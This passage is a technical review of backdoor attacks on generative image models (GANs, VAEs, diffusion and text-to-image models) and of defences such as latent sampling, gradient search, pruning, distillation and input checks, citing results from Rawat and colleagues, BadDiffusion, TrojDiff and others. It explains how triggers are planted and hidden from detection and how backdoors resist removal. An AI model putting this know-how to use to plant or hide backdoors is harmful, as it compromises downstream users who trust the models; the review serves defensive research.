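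There is a mathematical reason to hope that random sampling will reveal a backdoor. Suppose ordinary sampling could produce the trigger vector, and the target differs from every clean image by at least a distance $\epsilon$. Because the generator is continuous, there is some radius $\delta$ such that every vector within $\delta$ of the trigger gives an image less than $\epsilon$ from the target. No such image can belong to the clean data. The normal distribution gives every ball of vectors a positive probability, so a random draw has some chance of producing an abnormal image.

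This is Proposition 2 of Rawat and colleagues, who call that chance the detection probability. The proposition doesn't cover targets that overlap with the clean data, or the bypass, whose switch makes the generator discontinuous.

The detection probability may be positive and still far too small to matter. Rawat and colleagues give an example in which every number in the trigger is positive and the backdoor spills over so badly that every all-positive vector produces an abnormal picture. These vectors fill one orthant of the latent space, the equivalent of one quarter of a plane. Each number has a one-half chance of being positive, so with 128 numbers the detection probability is

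$$2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

If an event has probability $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. To reduce that chance to 5%, the defender needs about $3/p$ draws, which here is about $10^{39}$. At a billion pictures a second, generating them would take about $3 \times 10^{22}$ years. If a million samples include no abnormal ones, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of drawing an abnormal one is below about 3 in a million.

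A whole orthant is also a generous estimate of the region around the trigger that produces abnormal pictures. Two random vectors of 100 numbers usually lie about 14 units apart. If only vectors within 1 unit of a typical trigger produced abnormal pictures, about one random draw in $10^{101}$ would find them. For the StyleGAN backdoor, Rawat and colleagues generated pictures along a path through the trigger and saw them change rapidly from faces to the stop sign and back, which suggests that the region is small.

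An attacker can make the backdoor's output even rarer in ordinary samples by training the generator to change very steeply around the trigger, or by placing the trigger in a region far from the origin where ordinary draws almost never fall. A supplier could also recommend an unusual sampling distribution with gaps and put the trigger in one of them. Rawat and colleagues therefore treat any non-standard distribution as a warning sign.

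Sampling is more likely to find a trigger that fixes only a few numbers at ordinary values, but such a trigger can also spoil the generator's images. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks* (Ong, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes what amounts to a backdoor for a model's owner. When the owner supplies a trigger, the generator stamps a logo on the picture, which helps to prove who made the model. The trigger is a random vector with a few of its numbers set to a constant. With five numbers set to −10, a GAN trained on CIFAR10 had an FID of 26 (lower is better). With the same five set to 0, the FID was 276 and the logo also came out badly.

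Ong and colleagues explain that setting the constant to zero does not separate the triggers from ordinary inputs. About 0.8% of ordinary vectors have all five numbers within 0.5 of zero, so the generator would have to produce logos and ordinary pictures from almost the same inputs. Anyone who sampled from this model would notice something was wrong.

### What a million samples found

Rawat and colleagues sampled a million images from each of their small models and recorded how far the closest one was from the target, the cartoon devil's face. The distances are on the same scale as target distortion, so lower means closer.

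| | GAN, MNIST | GAN, CIFAR10 | VAE, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 1,078 | 1,757 |
| BAAAN | 1,824 | 337 | not applicable |
| TrAIL | 882 | 857 | 1,792 |
| ReD | 1,814 | 1,069 | 1,760 |
| ReX | 1,814 | 1,078 | 1,757 |

Sampling failed to detect ReD and ReX. On CIFAR10, the ReD model's closest image was at a distance of 1,069 from the target, barely less than the clean model's 1,078.

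TrAIL and BAAAN sometimes hid the backdoor less well. The closest sample from the BAAAN model on CIFAR10 was at 337, which is striking because a deliberate search of the clean model got no closer than 263. Both attacks train a generator from scratch, so part of the difference from the clean model may be ordinary variation between training runs, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap for BAAAN.

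A defender should still sample from the GAN, because sampling takes little effort and some attacks are careless or aren't designed to evade it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes an attack of the second kind, in which a GAN makes extra training images for a classifier and adds a trigger to some of them. The malicious behaviour is in the generator's weights, so reading its code doesn't reveal it. Inspecting the images could reveal it, but they usually go straight into the classifier's training set without anyone looking at them.

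### Searching for the hidden picture

Random sampling makes no use of gradients. In optimisation-based inspection, the defender starts from a random vector, measures how far the output is from a suspected target and follows the gradient to reduce the distance. The aim is to solve

$$\min_{z} \|G^*(z) - x_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

Rawat and colleagues ran this search from five random starting points, using the devil's face as $x_{\text{target}}$. When they tried several triggers, they reported the worst result for the defender, because an attacker could choose the trigger that was hardest to find.

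| | GAN, MNIST | GAN, CIFAR10 | VAE, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 821 | 263 | 961 |
| BAAAN | 0.08 | 0.22 | not applicable |
| TrAIL | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| ReD | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| ReX | 816 | 363 | 0.02 |

The search clearly detected the BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD attacks. On CIFAR10, it recovered the ReD target to within a distance of 0.0024, compared with 263 for the clean model.

The search may find a vector other than the attacker's trigger. On CIFAR10, the TrAIL trigger produced an image at an average distance of 2.3 from the target, and the search found vectors that came closer. This doesn't matter to the defender, because any vector that produces a near-perfect devil's face proves that the model contains one.

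The search failed to detect ReX in either GAN. On MNIST, it ended at almost the same distance as in the clean model. On CIFAR10, it ended at a larger distance than in the clean model, 362.5 against 263. ReX barely changes the model's ordinary behaviour, so a vector that gives about 263 almost certainly still existed, along with the planted one that gives 0.003. The search found neither, which means it got stuck.

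Rawat and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead towards the answer. But the same search succeeded on the ReX autoencoder, and it used only five starting points. A defender could try thousands on models of this size, and it is not known how many ReX backdoors would still go undetected.

The altered layer in StyleGAN looked normal to Rawat and colleagues, so they concluded that this kind of search seems to be the only way to detect that backdoor. But they made the backdoor with ReX, the attack that the search missed in both small GANs.

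A defender would also have to search over the 512 numbers that a user supplies. The untouched synthesis network can already draw a stop sign if someone sets its 9,216 input numbers freely, so a search over those numbers would flag every clean StyleGAN as backdoored too.

The biggest limitation is that all these scores depend on knowing the target. Rawat and colleagues gave the search the exact picture they had hidden. A defender may be able to guess the category, such as pornography or a particular logo, and could then measure similarity using a classifier's internal features instead of pixels. A defender with no guess can search for vectors whose outputs are far from the average training image or from typical samples. This might work, but without the clear contrast between 263 and 0.0024, and a strange picture is weak evidence of tampering when there is no known target to compare it with.

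### Pruning

A defender may be able to damage a backdoor without finding it. Pruning switches off the neurons that ordinary inputs activate least, since the backdoor may depend on them. The method was developed for classifiers, where the defender measures each neuron's average activity on a set of clean test images. A generator has no such set, so Rawat and colleagues used 10,000 random latent vectors. They pruned the output of the first dense layer in their MNIST GANs, starting with the least active units.

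Removing half of these activations changed the ordinary digits little and stopped the triggers for TrAIL, ReD and ReX from producing the devil's face. The pruned ReX model produced a normal digit from its trigger, while the other two produced a distorted picture. ReX's ordinary digits also changed the least, probably because ReX had doubled the size of the network and so had the most spare capacity.

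Pruning idle neurons did not remove the BAAAN backdoor. The image the model produced when triggered remained largely unchanged, as did its ordinary digits. Rawat and colleagues suggest that the model had more capacity than it needed. The backdoor may instead have used the same busy neurons as the digits, in which case pruning would not affect it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

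### Training a clean copy

Distillation is a more thorough approach, in which the defender trains a new generator, the student, to imitate the suspect one on random latent vectors. The student learns only from the pictures it sees, and these will almost certainly not include the attacker's target, because the attacker hid it from ordinary sampling by making the trigger rare.

Rawat and colleagues tried this on the same MNIST models, with students as large as the originals. Before distillation, each trigger gave a picture within 0.5 of the target. The results afterwards were:

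| Attack | Distance of triggered picture from target | Change in ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 980 | 12.2 |
| BAAAN | 1,418 | 14.4 |
| ReD | 2,304 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 2,314 | 24.1 |

For ReD and ReX, the student's output for the trigger was further from the devil's face than the closest of a million clean samples, which was at a distance of 1,820, so the target had gone. For TrAIL and BAAAN, the output was closer than that, so a trace of the target may have remained. Rawat and colleagues also found these two attacks the hardest to clean, which they thought unsurprising because both change the original training.

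The repair also changed the ordinary digits. The ReD attack had changed them by only 0.11 on the same measure, and the repair changed them about 160 times as much. Because the measure is a squared distance, it doesn't show whether the new digits were worse or only different, which would matter to a company that chose the generator for its quality.

Both removal methods have results only on small models that generate handwritten digits. Distilling StyleGAN would require training 26 million parameters, and matching pixels may be a poor way to train a student model to generate faces.

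### Does further training remove the backdoor?

Rawat and colleagues also suggest a less demanding option: continuing to train the suspect generator to reinforce its ordinary behaviour, which may make it forget the backdoor. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on something else, a tendency known as catastrophic forgetting.

Taken literally, the proposal would leave the generator unchanged. A generator that starts with its current weights and is trained to match its own current outputs already matches them perfectly, so the loss and the gradient are both zero. The defender has to disturb the weights first, for example by pruning, or use a different objective.

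The obvious alternative is to keep training on clean data with the original objective, but the evidence is discouraging. Ong and colleagues tested whether a thief could remove their logo this way. They continued training without the part of the loss that had planted the logo, then compared the logo that the trigger produced with the intended one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.75 is unmistakable. The score for an image-generating GAN fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, while its FID worsened from 26.5 to 30.5. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.83 for a GAN that sharpens low-resolution images, and from 0.90 to 0.85 for one that turns street maps of labelled regions into photographs.

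Planting a second logo by the same method damaged the first much more, reducing the scores to 0.49, 0.17 and 0.15. However, this "thief" knew how the owner had planted the first logo. A defender facing an unknown attacker would lack that knowledge, and planting a second logo leaves the model with a new backdoor.

*Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) reports the same outcome for the same three types of GAN. Further training slightly reduced the quality of ordinary images, but the triggered patterns remained clearly visible. Unlike Ong and colleagues' triggers, those for the image-generating GAN contained only numbers between 0 and 1, so no single number looks unusual. The paper is only modest further evidence, because it relies partly on rerunning earlier public code and its description of the set-up includes randomly labelled trigger images, which belong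 in an experiment on classifiers.

These results are compatible with the success of distillation, because a student that starts from fresh weights never learns the hidden response, whereas a generator that continues training already has it. Further training on ordinary vectors does little to change the generator's output at a trigger that those vectors never come near. So a defender should train a fresh copy if resources allow, and should not assume that a little extra training has removed the backdoor.

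An attacker could also prepare for attempts to remove a backdoor. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) describes a way to make an owner's invisible mark survive later changes to the weights. During training, the developer repeatedly adds random noise to the generator's weights and penalises any loss of the mark. The generator ends up with weights that can change slightly without losing the mark, which then survives pruning and further training better than earlier marks did. This mark appears in every image and needs no trigger, but the same training method might make a triggered backdoor harder to remove. Tests against attackers who took no such precautions may therefore overstate how well defences work.

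### Keeping the trigger away from the model

A defender can leave the backdoor in place and control the inputs instead. Rawat and colleagues recommend securing the random number generator, so that an attacker can neither set nor guess the seed.

A service that accepts latent vectors from users needs to check them too. The range check that blocks BAAAN's trigger would also block the −10 in the ownership logo's trigger. The service can also test the vector as a whole, for example by taking its average. A long random vector should average close to zero, while a trigger with every number between 0 and 1 averages near 0.5. Neither test would stop a ReD or ReX trigger drawn from the same normal distribution as ordinary inputs.

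Adding a little random noise to each input vector might keep a trigger from activating the backdoor. A trigger that affects only a tiny region is hard to find by sampling, but a small change to the vector should also be enough to miss that region. The amount of noise needed, and whether users would notice its effect on their images, would depend on the model.

### Defences since 2022

Researchers have since designed few defences for GANs. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* organises its task-specific defences around classification and object detection. *Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks* leaves defences to future work.

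Research on unlearning addresses a closely related problem. Moon, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, removed features such as a hairstyle from trained generators. They collected generated images that showed the feature, identified how the latent space represented it and retrained the model to leave it out. *Adapt then Unlearn* (2023) starts with samples that a user has marked as undesirable. It trains a copy of the generator to produce only such samples, then uses the change in weights to find the direction the original generator should avoid. It doesn't need any of the original training data.

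A backdoor's target doesn't appear among ordinary samples, so a defender would have nothing to mark. These methods could become useful once a search has found a vector that produces the target.

One defence designed for GANs works during training. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2022) studies federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each hospital trains its own generator and discriminator, and a central server averages the generators. In the attack, one of four hospitals pastes the same small patch onto all its training images. Its discriminator learns to recognise real images by the patch alone, so it gives the generator no useful feedback. That hospital's generator deteriorates, and averaging spreads the damage to the others. On skin-lesion images,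 a patch covering about 1.6% of the picture raised a standard measure of visual difference from real images by 54%.

Their defence, FedDetect, takes advantage of the fact that the malicious hospital's generator has an unusual training loss. After a warm-up period, the server collects each hospital's loss in every round and runs an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the values at random points and flags any that end up alone after few splits. If it flags hospital $i$ for the $c_i$-th time, the server multiplies that hospital's weight in the average by

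$$d^{\,c_i}, \qquad 0 < d < 1$$

so repeated flags soon reduce its influence to almost nothing. The server ignores a round in which the algorithm flags half the hospitals or more, on the assumption that attackers are a minority. Jin and Li report that the shared generator again produced high-quality images, which improved the diagnostic classifiers trained with them. An earlier version of the work, *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), combined detection with a second measure that stabilised each hospital's training.

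FedDetect stops poisoning that ruins everyone's images. Jin and Li call this attack a backdoor, but it does not aim for a finished generator with a secret latent vector that produces a chosen picture. An attack that left training undisturbed might not produce an unusual loss. The test was also easy, because Jin and Li divided the images among the four hospitals at random. Real hospitals have different patients and scanners, so an honest one with unusual data could look like an attacker. FedDetect also needs honest reports of the losses, which Jin and Li expect trusted software to ensure.

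Methods for detecting backdoors in classifiers may not work on GANs. In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) tried a spectral-signature check, which looks for training examples that stand out along the main direction of variation in a network's internal activity. It caught 10.5% of the poisoned samples, and only 30% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. If the test used a 30% poisoning rate, which the paper gives as an example, flagging samples at random would have produced the same share of poisoned samples. However, they trained their model on variations of a single image, so the result is weak evidence of how the check would perform on an ordinary training set.

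## Why did generative models get less attention than classifiers?

Pruning and the spectral-signature check both came from research on classifiers, which for years were the focus of nearly all work on attacks and defences. When Sun and colleagues surveyed the security of GANs and variational autoencoders in 2021, they found two papers on poisoning and seven on evasion (manipulating the inputs of a finished model). Seven more dealt with privacy, such as working out whether a particular picture was in the training set. They knew of no earlier survey of the subject, although classifiers already had several.

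Research on attacks already focused more on classifiers than on generative models in 2018. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) compared twelve leading attack methods, and all but one directly targeted classification. The survey covered autoencoders and generative models in a single paragraph, which discussed two papers.

Research on attacks against generative models also started about three years later than research on attacks against classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that barely visible changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and comparable attacks on autoencoders appeared around the end of 2016. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first backdoor poisoning attack on a classifier to 2017. BAAAN extended backdoor attacks to GANs in 2020.

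### No clear measure of success

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle suggested in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018) that few people had attacked autoencoders "possibly because those attacks are hard both to perform and to assess". An attacker has to control thousands of pixels at once in the picture an autoencoder produces, but only has to change one or two of the probabilities in a classifier's short list.

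An attack on a classifier succeeds when the wrong label gets the highest probability. Attacks on generative models have no such threshold, because one picture can come to look like another gradually. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ran each attack at many strengths and plotted how much it distorted the input against how close the output came to the target. The area under the curve, on a scale where 1 means complete resistance, lets a researcher compare two models, but it doesn't define the point at which an attack has worked. Defenders have the same difficulty judging whether a repair has worked, as the distilled digits in the previous section showed.

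Papers by Sun and colleagues and by Rawat and colleagues point out that generative models lack the confidence scores of a classifier. Sun and colleagues were explaining why certain privacy attacks on classifiers don't carry over to generative models. Extending the point to backdoors is a plausible inference, because many classifier defences need a correct answer to compare with. In one method that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the defender adds a training example, measures the model's accuracy and discards the example if the accuracy falls. In another, the defender searches for a pattern that reliably makes the model misclassify test images. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for a GAN, because there is no correct picture for a random latent vector.

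Defences that look at how a network responds to its training examples are also harder to apply to GANs, because the generator never receives a training image. Only the discriminator does, and developers often throw it away when training ends.

### No obvious way in

Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attack on a classifier requires control of both the training data and the data the model sees later. The second is often easy to get. For example, an attacker can stick a small trigger patch on an object and hold it up to a camera. But a GAN's operator usually draws the latent vectors, so the attacker has to rely on an insider, a careless web service or a known seed.

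Researchers who attacked generative models had to justify why anyone would do so, though nobody has shown that this discouraged them. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) thought they had to describe a plausible reason for an attack as well as an attack that worked. In their scenario, two people use a shared variational autoencoder to compress the pictures they send each other. The attacker puts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes it and passes it on, and the receiver's decoder turns it into a request for money. This could happen if people used autoencoders in this way, but it needs far more setting up than an attack on a face-recognition system.

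Attackers could, however, poison models that kept learning from the public. The first real-world poisoning case in the NIST taxonomy is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

### Difficult training and limited use

Training difficulty is a weaker explanation. Rawat and colleagues call generative models notoriously difficult to train, and anyone testing an attack that trains a model from scratch has to cope with that. But researchers did most of their early experiments on small models of handwritten digits, which take little compute to train.

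It is also unclear how much of the gap low use explains. Rawat and colleagues described generative models as already widespread in industry, though they had some reason to stress this in a paper about the danger of attacks on these models. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that predictive systems, which include classifiers, still accounted for most industrial applications. Classifiers were also moving into self-driving cars and phone security, where errors could do immediate harm. So generative models were probably used less and for less critical tasks, which would have made them a lower priority.

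Sun and colleagues argue that generative models advanced so fast that security research was still in its infancy. Age alone doesn't explain much, because GANs date from 2014, only two years after deep classifiers came to dominate computer vision. Shared tools may matter more. Akhtar and Mian credit much of the growth in attack research to authors who published their code, and they mention software libraries that collected the attacks. Researchers could build on these resources when developing new attacks on classifiers, but they often had to devise a way to measure success before they could attack a generator.

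### Did generative models seem safer?

Early results may also have made generative models look less urgent. Akhtar and Mian relayed a finding that autoencoders seemed much more robust to altered inputs than classifiers. It came from Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, who worked with MNIST and with SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They took 25 random pairs of images and tried to alter the first image in each pair so that the autoencoder would rebuild the second. The attack minimises

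$$\Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\,\|d\|$$

where $d$ is the change to the input, $z_a$ and $z_t$ are the latent representations of the altered image and the target, $\Delta$ is the difference between them, and $C$ sets the penalty for large changes. They tried 100 values of $C$ for each pair.

Input changes as small as those typical of attacks on classifiers left the autoencoder's reconstruction almost unchanged. Producing a close match to the target required heavy distortion of the input. Between these extremes, similarity to the target increased roughly in proportion to the distortion.

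Classifiers did give way suddenly, but Tabacof and colleagues traced this to the last step of the calculation, which turns internal scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ is the score. Raising $s$ steadily from −2 to 2 takes the probability from 12% to 88%, and the label flips on the way. When they plotted the scores instead of the probabilities, the trade-off for classifiers was linear too. Part of the autoencoders' apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing a picture, which changes by degrees, with a label, which doesn't.

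Kos and colleagues reached a less comforting conclusion after attacking variational autoencoders and VAE-GANs (autoencoders also trained with a discriminator) on MNIST, SVHN and the CelebA faces. Their most consistent attack also matched latent representations. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 altered house numbers came out as convincing zeros, the digit the attackers had chosen.

Kos and colleagues also disagreed with Tabacof and colleagues about a second method, which aims directly at the output picture. Tabacof and colleagues had found that it only blurred the result, while Kos and colleagues called theirs very successful, and on faces it did even better than the latent attack. But on SVHN only about 5 of 100 results could pass for zeros, so the method seems to depend heavily on the data and the model.

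The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Kos and colleagues attached a classifier to the encoder of their MNIST model and attacked it too. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, and every wrong answer was the attackers' target digit, but many of the reconstructed digits did not turn into that target. The generative model was harder to fool than the classifier here too. The changes to the inputs were also not always subtle. Of the twelve altered house numbers they show, two already looked like zeros, and two more looked like either the original or the target digit depending on where the viewer focused.

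Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues then showed how much a model's apparent resistance depends on the type of attack. They tested several autoencoders, including DRAW, which builds up a picture in steps. On their scale, expressed here out of 100, the most resistant version of DRAW scored 95 against attacks on the latent representation, which alone would suggest it was almost immune, but only 47 against attacks on the output. A simple variational autoencoder scored 25 and 27.

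None of these experiments involved a backdoor. Resistance to altered inputs does not protect a model against someone who changes its weights, as the ReD and ReX attacks did to an autoencoder.

### What changed after 2022

Text-to-image models gave attackers access to the model's input, because users write the prompts. A trigger can be a word that the attacker types or waits for someone else to type. Truong and colleagues add that diffusion models are often trained on openly collected data and shared on sites such as Hugging Face, so poisoned examples and manipulated copies of the models can spread easily.

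Language models have the same weaknesses on a larger scale. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, far more than anyone could read. They also note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build applications on it. One corrupted model can therefore affect many products whose makers had no part in training it.

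Users now download parts of models too. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) concerns backdoors in adapters, small sets of weights that people add to a text-to-image model to change what it can generate.

Researchers began to attack diffusion models in earnest even though these models have no more labels or confidence scores than GANs did, and the large ones are expensive to train. This suggests that easy access and wide use mattered more to attackers than a clear measure of success. The comparison isn't perfect, because prompts also made success easier to measure by giving researchers a request to check the picture against.

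### Is there still a gap in 2026?

Judging by the number of papers, text-to-image models are no longer neglected. In 2024, Truong and colleagues could find no survey of diffusion-model security. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites three surveys of the security or trustworthiness of such models, including theirs. New defences appeared throughout 2026. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) presents a method to detect and remove backdoors in diffusion models, and cites two removal methods from 2025. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses backdoors in language models that generate text by diffusion. It also cites BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences for language models.

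These examples show that the field is active, but not how it compares in size with research on classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, but don't divide them by type of model. The short list of recent defences in the previous section suggests that GANs have gained much less from the new interest.

Page counts in the NIST taxonomy are a rough guide to where the attention went. Poisoning takes up about nine pages in the part on predictive AI and less than three in the part on generative AI. Attacks through prompts, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, take up about ten. Much of the new work on generative models has therefore gone into manipulating finished models, which requires no access to the training data or the weights.

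The difference is larger for defences. Vassilev and colleagues write that measures against poisoning in generative AI "largely overlap" with those for predictive AI. Some of these transfer easily, such as checking that a downloaded dataset matches the one its publisher released. But they also report that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. Such a defence may have been tested for years, but never on a text-to-image model.

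Some of the best guarantees for classifiers depend on labels. In one approach, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and lets them vote on the label. Each poisoned example can corrupt only the classifier trained on its part, and changing one vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning label leads by 21 votes, ten added poisoned examples cannot change the result. The same vote would not work for image generators, because a hundred of them given the same prompt would produce a hundred different pictures.

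Researchers have also spent longer trying to break defences for classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another that defeated 13 defences with attacks designed specifically against them. Many defences for generative models are only a year or two old, so fewer of them have probably been tested this way. Even for classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list protection against poisoned models from suppliers as a critical open problem.

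## How are diffusion and text-to-image models backdoored?

A diffusion model takes in noise, and a text-to-image model also takes in a prompt, so an attacker can put the trigger in the noise or the prompt. This choice affects which defences can work, because searching for a suspicious shift in the noise will not find a trigger word, and checking prompts does not help with a model that takes none. The options for defence also depend on which part of the model the attacker changed, since a defender with a clean copy of that part may be able to swap it in.

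### Triggers in the starting noise

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, made a generator of celebrity faces produce one particular picture of a cat whenever its starting noise contained a pair of eyeglasses. Their attack, BadDiffusion, trains the model on two noising processes at once. The first is the ordinary process, which mixes a training image $x_0$ with noise:

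$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The altered process starts from the target $x'_0$, here the cat, and has one extra term:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

In both processes, $t$ is the step, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. The altered process adds $r$, a clean training image with the trigger pasted onto it. When $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is 0.5, the ordinary process gives a half-strength face under noise, while the altered one gives a half-strength cat and a half-strength $r$ under the same noise. At the last step, the ordinary process leaves noise centred on zero, and the altered one leaves noise centred on $r$.

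To get from this shifted noise back to the cat, the model has to remove $r$ a little at a time. Each altered noising step adds $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$, where $\alpha_t$ is the coefficient for that single step and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the coefficients so far. The standard sampling code has no instruction to subtract this amount, but it does subtract whatever the denoiser predicts, after rescaling it. On poisoned examples, BadDiffusion therefore trains the denoiser to predict

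$$\epsilon + \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,r$$

instead of $\epsilon$ alone. The fraction cancels the rescaling, so each step removes some noise and the right amount of $r$, and the target remains. Ordinary noise carries no trace of the trigger, so the denoiser predicts $\epsilon$ as usual and the result is a face. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds only the trigger to the noise, without the training image that surrounded it in $r$.

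Such a trigger almost never appears by chance. One trigger was a grey square of 14 by 14 pixels, which covers 588 numbers in a colour image. In ordinary noise, the average of those numbers nearly always lies within 0.15 of zero, so a uniform shift of, say, half a unit would practically never occur. As with GANs, someone therefore has to supply the trigger. This is easier with diffusion models because people also use them to repair damaged pictures, so an outsider might only have to upload a picture containing the trigger. In the inpainting tests, the backdoored model restored ordinary pictures but produced the target when the damaged picture contained the trigger.

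Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR10 model for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with two triggers and five targets. The poison rate is the share of training examples that went through the altered process. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how closely the triggered output matched the target, with 1 meaning identical. The ranges cover all ten combinations:

| Poison rate | SSIM with the target | FID of ordinary images |
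|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 0.27–0.65 | 8.1–9.9 |
| 10% | 0.92–0.99 | 7.4–11.0 |
| 20% | 0.99–1.00 | 7.7–12.9 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 7.7–20.1 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 7.2–55.4 |

According to the paper, a rate of 5% is sufficient in most settings, but judging by these figures, fine-tuning seems to need 10%. When the researchers trained models from scratch for 400 epochs, 5% was enough to give an SSIM of at least 0.999 for both targets they tried. The face model needed about 20%.

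The backdoored models often had a better FID than the original, perhaps because they had trained for longer. A control trained on clean data for the same time should have shown whether this was the cause. But the paper reports an FID of about 28.6 for the control and describes that as better than 14.8, although a lower FID is better, so the cause remains unclear.

The term "poison rate" can also be misleading, because an attacker could not plant this backdoor just by contributing poisoned images. As in the GAN attacks, the attacker has to run the training.

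### A different shift, and different samplers

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, also shifted the noise, but reduced its spread as well. For target images, they kept the ordinary formula but replaced $\epsilon$ with

$$\gamma\,\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger image and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise remains. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the starting input was a blend of 40% Hello Kitty picture and 60% noise. In a second version, the trigger was a small white square in one corner.

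TrojDiff tested three kinds of target on CIFAR10: a class the model had already learned (horses), one it had not (handwritten 8s) and a single picture of Mickey Mouse. When horses were the target, a classifier recognised 90.1% of the images generated with the Hello Kitty trigger as horses, about the same as the 90.0% it recognised among real test photographs. For the white square trigger, the figure was 79.3%. With either trigger, the model produced 8s more than 99% of the time when they were the target, and copied the Mickey Mouse picture almost exactly. Averaged over the two triggers, the FID of ordinary images rose by at most 0.20 compared with a model that had the same extra training on clean data. This comparison is better evidence of stealth than BadDiffusion's comparison with the original model.

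The triggered results depend on special sampling code that accounts for the shift at every step. A user who runs the standard code with ordinary noise gets ordinary pictures. An attacker who publishes only the weights would still need a way to run the special code on triggered noise.

BadDiffusion needs no special code, but its success depends on which sampler the victim uses. In one test at a 10% poison rate, the average squared error against the target was 0.009 with the original sampler and 0.128 with DDIM, a faster sampler that adds no fresh randomness. A clean model's error was 0.148, so the backdoor barely worked with DDIM.

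Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, traced this failure to a factor of two. They wrote the altered process more generally as

$$x'_t = \hat\alpha(t)\,x'_0 + \hat\rho(t)\,r + \hat\beta(t)\,\epsilon$$

where $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ are the model's own schedules for image and noise, and $\hat\rho$ rises from 0 to 1. BadDiffusion is the case $\hat\rho(t) = 1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. A sampler without fresh randomness gives the learned correction half as much weight, so the part that removes $r$ has to be twice as large. VillanDiffusion makes this adjustment and so works with several fast samplers that users already have. The attacker does seem to need some idea of which kind of sampler the victim will use, since one prediction cannot have both sizes.

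*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the three attacks with a single formula that has three adjustable coefficients. Because all three attacks rely on a fixed shift in the noise, a defender can try to reconstruct that shift from the model.

The BadDiffusion paper also reports a simple countermeasure, found by accident, which is to clip the sampler's estimate of the finished image to the valid range of pixel values at every step. For one backdoor with a 10% poison rate, clipping reduced the SSIM with the target from 0.96 to 0.28 and left the FID almost unchanged. But Chou and colleagues found it less effective against VillanDiffusion.

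An attacker can also use the step number $t$, which the sampling code passes to the denoiser. *Watch Your Step* (2026) describes a hidden channel based on "shadow" step values that do not match the sampler's schedule. A defender who controls the code can detect the mismatch by comparing the number the sampler issued with the one the denoiser received, but not by inspecting the noise and the prompt.

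### Triggers in the prompt

An attacker who uses a trigger word has to connect it to the target somewhere between the prompt and the image. Published attacks have changed the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and the rest of the denoiser. The cross-attention layers multiply the encoded prompt $c$ by two weight matrices to get the keys $K = W_k c$ and values $V = W_v c$.

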